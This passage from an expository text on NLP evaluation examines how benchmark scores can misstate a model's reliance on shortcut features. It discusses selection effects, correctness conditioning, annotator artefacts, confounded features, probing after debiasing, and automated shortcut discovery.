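Some of this increase is expected, since the excluded cases had little or no accuracy to lose. But if the never-solved cases had stayed at zero, excluding them would have raised the average only to about 15.8 points. To reach 17.1, their accuracy must have risen by about 5 points when the red herring was present. This rise probably occurred because the models could sometimes solve these problems and had been unlucky in all ten original attempts, not because the red herring helped. By the same logic, some of the remaining cases had been lucky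 and would have lost accuracy on a second try even without a red herring. Using some of the original attempts to choose cases and the rest as the baseline for measuring the loss would reduce this distortion. Akimitsu uses the full sample for the main result.

### Keeping only the questions a model got right

Researchers often restrict a paired test to questions that the model first answered correctly, because only those can become wrong. In the invented table at the start of this section, the restriction leaves 870 questions, of which 90 (10.3%) become wrong. It excludes the 30 questions that improved. If 60 answers had changed in each direction at random, the edit would have had no effect, but the restricted test would still seem to show one, because 60 of the 840 initially correct answers (7.1%) would have become wrong.

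The restriction also reintroduces the difficulty problem. The questions that a model gets right are easier on average, and the set differs between models. A strong model's set includes many hard questions that a weak model gets wrong, so comparing the two models again means comparing their results on different questions.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how large the distortion is. They studied tests of whether the reasoning that a model writes out reflects how it actually reaches its answer. Their test changes an intermediate value in an arithmetic problem and checks whether the model gives the correct new answer. Let C be 1 if the model solved the original and 0 if not, and let A be 1 if it solved the changed version. The score among originally solved problems is E[AC]/E[C], where E means an average over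 all problems, and the score for all problems is E[A]. The difference between them is

gap = E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = Cov(A, C)/P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when problems solved in one version also tend to be solved in the other. A model called GLM-5.3 gave these results on 1,000 problems:

| | Changed version right | Changed version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 299 | 216 |
| Original wrong | 208 | 277 |

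It solved 50.7% of all changed problems, but 58.1% of those whose originals it had solved. The covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515 = 0.0379, and dividing by 0.515 gives the gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps between 1.6 and 6.0 points, though the two smallest could be due to chance.

To see how much of this came from difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by D, the number of steps that could be edited, and split the covariance:

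Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

The first term is the part of the gap that comes from differences between groups. On problems with one editable step, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92% of the changed versions, while on problems with seven steps it solved 42% and 32%. Keeping only solved originals therefore favours short problems, where the score is high. This term accounts for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3 and 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only two models with this breakdown.

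These shares are rough estimates of the role of difficulty. The 95% interval for GLM-5.3 runs from 27% to 69%, and the one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is too wide to be useful. The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3 did worst on original problems with eleven editable steps, but it solved 55% of their changed versions, a higher rate than for changed problems with three to eight steps. When Pan and Pan grouped the same answers by how far the edit moved the correct result, the share was 26.6%. The gap that remains within groups could still partly reflect difficulty that neither measure captures.

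They advise scoring every problem whenever the correct answer to the edited version is known. This is easy for SQuAD passages with an added sentence because the answer stays the same. Jia and Liang calculated their F1 scores on all 1,000 questions in their sample.

### Changing the training data instead

A researcher can also keep the test questions the same and change the training data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* to find out why models do badly on questions written by certain annotators. Crowdsourced datasets often depend on a few prolific annotators, and in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, one person wrote 24% of the questions. They tested BERT-Base on one annotator's questions after training it on everyone else's. For one OpenBookQA annotator, the model's accuracy was 13.5 points lower than on a random sample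 of the same size, and for another it was 8.2 points higher.

A model could score low on an annotator's questions because they were hard, or because it had learned to rely on other annotators' habits of wording. To separate the two explanations, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the annotator's questions into the training set, removed other questions to keep its size the same, and tested the model on the rest of the annotator's questions. They reasoned that the score would rise quickly if the problem was unfamiliar wording, but not if the questions were inherently hard.

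On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a dataset of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific annotators, but it barely changed on MNLI. The researchers conclude that annotators' style matters in the first two datasets, and that difficulty explains most of the variation between annotators in MNLI.

The rise in accuracy is strong evidence that the questions were not just too hard for BERT-Base. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a superficial style, because one person's questions may also share topics or facts, and training on those would help too. Accuracy also rose for annotators on whose questions the model had already scored above average, so the gain is not limited to annotators with low initial scores.

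Geva and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the MNLI result. The dataset is much larger than OpenBookQA and depends less on a few people, so a small change to the training set may have little effect. In OpenBookQA, moving 30% of the most prolific annotator's questions brings that person's share of the training set to about 9%. In MNLI the same step brings it to about 3%, and the model has already seen more than 350,000 examples by other people. Repeating the MNLI test with a training set as small and concentrated as OpenBookQA's would help show whether the accuracy stayed the same because of difficulty or dataset size.

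## When does a score misstate reliance on a shortcut?

A model that ignores a feature can still have a 9-point gap if the questions without the feature are harder, as in the invented example at the start. If those questions are easier overall, the gap can shrink or disappear even when the model relies on the feature and loses 9 points without it at each level of difficulty.

| | Share of easy questions | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard | Overall accuracy |
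|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A, feature present | 50% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Segment B, feature absent | 80% | 86% | 56% | 80% |

The raw gap and the prediction bias are both zero. But if the feature had been present in segment B, the model would have scored 89% there instead of 80%. The difference in difficulty contributes (0.50 − 0.80) × 30 = −9 points to the gap, which cancels the 9 points lost within difficulty levels.

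Comparing the model with humans can make this worse. Annotators who ignore the feature and have segment A's accuracy at each difficulty level would score 80% on A and 89% on B. Their prediction bias would be about 4.1, because the formula counts a gap in either direction. The model's score of zero would be lower, so the model would look less biased than people. Comparing raw, signed gaps (A minus B) avoids this mistake. The model's gap is 0 and the annotators' is −9, and the difference is the model's 9 points of reliance on the feature.

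A score can also understate reliance when a shortcut causes errors in both segments. The word-distance heuristic measures how far the correct answer is from the question's words, but not whether a wrong answer is closer. For example, the question about the religion that the Yuan discouraged belongs in the near segment, but FastQA's wrong answer, "Tibetan", is closer to "Buddhism" than the correct answer is. If closeness caused that mistake, the mistake lowered accuracy on near questions and narrowed the accuracy gap between the segments.

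The accuracy gap between two segments can be very different from how often a model uses a shortcut. Suppose a wrong phrase is closest in 10% of near questions and 30% of far ones. A model that always picks the closest phrase of the right type then scores 90% on near questions and 70% on far ones. The gap is 20 points, although the model uses the shortcut for every answer, because the gap measures how much more often the shortcut fails on far questions.

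### Features that occur together

Long answers may also tend to be far from the question's words. A model that has trouble only with long answers will then have a gap for distance too. In this invented set of 1,000 questions, distance makes no difference to the model at either length:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 700 questions, 90% correct | 100 questions, 70% correct |
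| Far | 100 questions, 90% correct | 100 questions, 70% correct |

Comparing by length alone gives accuracies of 90% on short answers and 70% on long ones. Across 200 long answers, that 20-point gap amounts to 40 extra errors, which is the correct total. Comparing by distance alone gives 87.5% on near answers and 80% on far ones, or 15 extra errors across 200 far answers. Adding the two results gives 55 extra errors, but this counts 15 errors on long answers twice, because half of the far answers are long and only an eighth of the near ones are.

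If the model makes extra errors only when both features are present, each of those errors is counted twice. Suppose each of the four cells has 100 questions, and the model gets 90% right in three cells and 50% in the cell for long, far answers. Comparing questions with and without either feature gives 70% against 90%, or 40 extra errors per feature and 80 in total. The model made only 40 extra errors, and all of them depend on both features, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

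The seven heuristics of Mikula and colleagues probably overlap. Word distance, shared words, keyword similarity and subject position all depend on which of the question's words appear in the passage or the answer, or where. The published scores cover one feature at a time. A two-by-two table crossing two features would help, but some cells would be small. If keyword similarity and word distance were unrelated, only about 149 of SQuAD's 10,570 development questions would fall in the worse segment for both, and the margin of error on an accuracy of 75% would be 7 points. For length and word distance, the same assumption gives about 490 questions and a margin of 4 points.

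The debiasing experiments give a little evidence about whether the scores overlap. If two scores measured reliance on the same shortcut, debiasing that lowers one should also lower the other. Mikula and colleagues took the most successful case for each debiasing method and checked the scores for the other features. These rose on average by 0.31 points for confidence regularisation, 0.38 for ReSam and 0.6 for LearnedMixin. So the scores don't simply duplicate each other, though changes this small could be noise.

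### Which correlations count as spurious?

Even a correctly measured gap is a fault only if the model should have ignored the feature, and researchers disagree about when it should. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues take the strictest view in *Competency Problems* (2021). They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature gives any information about the right label. If there are two labels, each should have a 50% probability given any single word. They regard language understanding as such a problem, so they consider every simple correlation between a word and a label spurious.

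Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in positive film reviews. They argue that this reflects how people write reviews, not what the word contributes in a particular sentence, where it may be negated or sarcastic. A competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation is useful to someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately, but they object to counting that success as understanding.

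They also show how easily such correlations arise. Suppose dataset writers discard a share r of the examples in which a word goes with the label they don't expect. The other label's probability, given the word, becomes

p = 1/(2 − r)

With r = 0.1, p is 52.6% instead of 50%. To detect the difference, Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀ over the n appearances of the word:

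z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

A word that appears 100 times would have a z of about 0.5, which chance could easily explain, but a word that appears 10,000 times would have a z of 5.3. A bigger dataset collected in the same way therefore has more detectable artefacts. In SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the words with the strongest evidence of correlation with a label included "for", "to" and "there". Models learn such correlations. Given only a single word, a model trained on SNLI assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for strongly correlated words than for weakly correlated ones.

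Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a correlation with the label and an effect on the label can each exist without the other. If reviewers happen to like pizza, "pizza" will correlate with positive reviews, but replacing it with "sushi" would not change what a review expresses. For the reverse case, suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "is delicious" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "is disappointing" and half say it "isn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't correlate with the label, even though swapping it for "disappointing" always reverses the meaning.

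Only this exact balance removes the correlations for both the adjective and the negation, and real text will almost never have it. Nearly every word therefore correlates with some label, and a statistical test can't identify which correlations are harmful. Eisenstein concludes that identifying them requires knowledge of the task. He would focus on features like "pizza", which correlate with the label even though replacing them wouldn't change the label, because these correlations are the most likely to fail on new data.

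Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this into two quantities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that putting the feature into an example with a different label would produce the label in question. They call a feature spurious if it is not fully sufficient, and admit that this could include almost everything in language. The more useful distinction is between two kinds of spurious feature:

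- An irrelevant feature has low necessity as well as low sufficiency. A director's name in a film review is an example.
- A necessary feature has high necessity but low sufficiency. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds over time. Without "not", there is no contradiction, but "not" doesn't create a contradiction in every pair of sentences.

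Joshi and colleagues wrote these definitions for classification, but they also clarify the features of SQuAD. The extra clause inserted into the church passage moved the dates away from the church's name without changing the correct answer, so distance is irrelevant. Shared words do matter, because if the passage no longer named St. Kazimierz Church, nothing would connect the dates to the question. Every good reader relies on such words, in the sense that changing them would change the reader's answer, but it would be a fault to use them instead of reading the rest of the sentence.

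Features that are irrelevant to the answer need different tests from features that are necessary to it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, distinguishes invariance tests, where an edit shouldn't change the answer, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal edit should. An invariance test suits word distance. For a necessary feature, researchers have to keep the feature fixed and change something else, which can reintroduce difficulty as a confounder.

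Joshi and colleagues show how much this matters for word overlap in natural language inference, where the suspected shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. They tested models on two sets of high-overlap pairs: HANS, which was written to catch this shortcut, and pairs from MNLI's ordinary development data.

| High-overlap pairs | Accuracy of BERT-Base | Accuracy of RoBERTa-Large |
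|---|---|---|
| HANS, second sentence follows | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| HANS, second sentence does not follow | 12.9% | 56.2% |
| Gap on HANS, in points | 86.3 | 43.7 |
| MNLI, second sentence follows | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| MNLI, second sentence does not follow | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| Gap on MNLI, in points | 13.9 | 3.5 |

RoBERTa-Large seems to depend heavily on word overlap in HANS and hardly at all in the other test. The correct label for a HANS pair often depends on the passive voice or on words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. But a model that relies on overlap only when the grammar is unfamiliar is still using a shortcut.

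A gap can also remain when the shortcut doesn't predict the label in the training data. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, so overlap carried no information about the label. The model did badly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the second sentence followed from the first. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" at the end of the sentence, accuracy was similar with and without it.

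Their explanation is that the two kinds of pair need different skills. Matching "the whole week" to "the entire week" requires knowing a synonym, while inferring "a cold place" from northern Canada requires knowledge of the world. This is plausible, but the experiment is more extreme than training on an ordinary balanced dataset, because the model never saw low-overlap pairs in training. Still, the experiment shows that a gap for a necessary feature can have a cause other than a correlation in the training data.

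### A feature can remain in the model after its score falls

Prediction bias depends only on a model's answers, so the model may still represent the feature internally even if debiasing brings the score to zero. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this with probes in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal representation of an example and predicts one property of the example, such as whether the second sentence only repeats words from the first.

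Compression measures how easily the probe recovered the property. It is the number of bits needed to transmit the property's labels without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A higher ratio means the property is easier to extract. The table gives results for BERT-Base models trained on MNLI. The property is whether the second sentence is a sequence of words from the first, and the last column is accuracy on HANS pairs where this cue points to the wrong answer.

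| Training | Compression | Accuracy when the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No training on MNLI | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Product of experts is LearnedMixin with the weight g fixed at 1. Debiased focal loss gives less weight to training examples that a weak, biased model already answers well. The study includes several versions of both. The bias model in the product-of-experts row is built on overlap features, and the one in the last row is a very small language model. All three debiased models resisted the cue much better than the ordinary model, yet the cue was easier to extract from them.

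Mendelson and Belinkov found the same pattern for every debiasing method on MNLI's two overlap features, but on SNLI, confidence regularisation raised accuracy on misleading overlap pairs from 48.4% to 62.0% while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. They also report that in six of seven comparisons, the methods that improved accuracy most tended to raise compression most. However, each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level. The evidence that debiasing usually leaves the feature in place is therefore stronger than the evidence that better debiasing makes it more prominent.

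One possible explanation is the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features. To handle "not" correctly, a model has to detect the word and combine it with the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues tested this distinction with sequences of numbers, using one task in which the symbol 2 was irrelevant to the label and another in which its presence reversed the label. When the symbol no longer correlated with the label in training, it became harder to extract in the first task but stayed easy to extract in the second.

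Their results on real data partly agree. Balancing the training set lowered the compression for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2 and left the figure for word overlap almost unchanged, at 3.6 compared with 3.5. But the other two debiasing methods they tried barely changed the compression for "!!", which was 42.9 with one and 48.5 with the other. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed word overlap from the representations and hardly changed when they removed "!!", so the overlap information had been helping the models somewhat.

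A probe can't replace a score based on answers, because a model may use the information it represents legitimately or not use it at all. A low score also doesn't show that debiasing has erased the feature. Further training on data with the old correlation might lead the model to use the feature again.

### Shortcuts that nobody listed

A model could score zero on all seven of SQuAD's heuristics and still rely on an eighth feature. One way to address this is to give a model so little information that any success needs explaining. For multiple-choice tests, *BenchMarker* withholds the question and then asks the models to guess what it was.

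Suppose the options of a multiple-choice question are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. Another language model judges whether the inferred question matches the real one, and the toolkit flags a shortcut only if the two don't match. The judge agreed with human labels in 82% of cases. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but the toolkit flagged only 6%.

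Models were slightly less accurate on flagged questions in 11 of the 12 datasets, which is odd because a shortcut should make a question easier. Averaged over datasets, the ten models tested scored 73% on flagged questions and 77% on the others. Dividing the unflagged questions into two groups makes this result less surprising. The first row of this table comes from subtracting the published figures for flagged questions from those for all questions that models solved from the options.

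| Result when models saw only the options | Share of questions | Accuracy with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, question recovered | 37% | 87% |
| Right answer, question not recovered (flagged) | 12% | 77% |
| Wrong answer | 51% | 69% |

The flagged questions seem hard compared with questions so typical that a model can reconstruct them from the options, but easy compared with questions whose options reveal less. The 8-point difference between the last two rows is partly due to the flagged questions coming from a different mix of datasets. Within the same datasets, the difference is about 5 points, and only six of the twelve datasets show it clearly. The shortcut may help a little, or the flagged questions may be somewhat easier even without it.

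When the comparison was repeated using item response theory, flagged questions were again harder in 11 datasets. The exception was SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam. But when all questions were pooled, the flagged ones were slightly easier, at −0.172 compared with −0.138, where lower means easier.

The reversal comes from the mix of datasets, much like the hidden reliance in the first example. About half of the flagged questions come from PIQA, SocialIQA and OpenBookQA, which are fairly easy for the models. Within a dataset, flagged questions are about 0.11 harder on average, with each dataset weighted by its number of flagged questions. But their concentration in easy datasets lowers their average difficulty by about 0.14, which more than offsets that difference.

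The item response analysis can't be used to tell whether difficulty explains why models do worse on flagged questions within a dataset, because it estimates difficulty from the same ten models' answers. The estimates mostly reflect those models' accuracy, and the study has no human results to compare them with. Selection is one likely explanation, because the toolkit leaves out questions that models can reconstruct, and those are the easiest. Poor writing may also contribute. Models scored 75% on questions with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest, and a writer who leaves clues in the options may make other mistakes too.

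The analysis also estimates each question's discrimination, which is how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The toolkit's creators report higher discrimination for flagged questions, but the published averages are slightly lower for those questions (1.253 compared with 1.284). Lower discrimination would be expected for questions with giveaways, though the difference is small.

A flag also means only that a shortcut is available. A model that can see the question may ignore the odd one out and answer in the intended way. Testing for reliance would require changing the options so that the clue points to a wrong answer, then checking whether the model chooses that answer.

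### Letting a model propose the features

Another approach is to generate a long list of candidate features automatically. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, do this for models that answer questions about images. To find out what a model relies on when it recognises a fire hydrant, they ask GPT-4 for up to 32 things that often appear near hydrants, such as a road. An object detector then ranks photographs of hydrants by how clearly each of these things is visible. The score is

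gap = accuracy on the K highest-ranked images − accuracy on the K lowest-ranked images

averaged over three wordings of the question "is there a fire hydrant?". They compute this for every candidate and keep the one with the largest gap.

Llama 3.2, now an old model, recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. GPT-4o-mini, also old, was 20.4 points more accurate with the chosen cue than without it (88.0% against 67.6%), averaged across the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

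Selecting the largest of many measured gaps exaggerates its size, just as the threshold search can exaggerate prediction bias. Even if 32 candidates had no effect and their errors were independent, the largest measured gap would be about two standard errors on average. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that chance doesn't account for them, but the 20.4 points probably include some of this inflation. They also caution that their figures can't be used to rank models, because the method isn't guaranteed to find each model's strongest cue.

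Images without the cues may also be harder for other reasons. A hydrant in a warehouse, for example, might be smaller, darker or partly hidden. Human annotators checked the cues the detector had identified and agreed with it on 93% of the COCO images they examined, but that doesn't show whether people would also find the images without cues harder.

Hosseini and colleagues also showed the models pictures without the object and counted how often they reported seeing it. Llama 3.2 reported a nonexistent hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. Small or hidden hydrants can't explain this, because the pictures contained no hydrants. Street scenes do contain posts and bins that look a bit like hydrants, so difficulty might still play a part. Even so, the cue moved the model towards "yes" whether or not a hydrant was there, which reliance on the cue predicts and poor visibility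 does not.

In reading comprehension, a similar test could use questions that the passage doesn't answer, like those in SQuAD 2.0. Researchers could vary how close a plausible wrong answer is to the question's words in the passage and count how often a model returns it. The passage would contain no correct answer, so a model couldn't fail merely because the correct answer was long or far from those words. People would have to take the same test, because the wrong answer might mislead them too.
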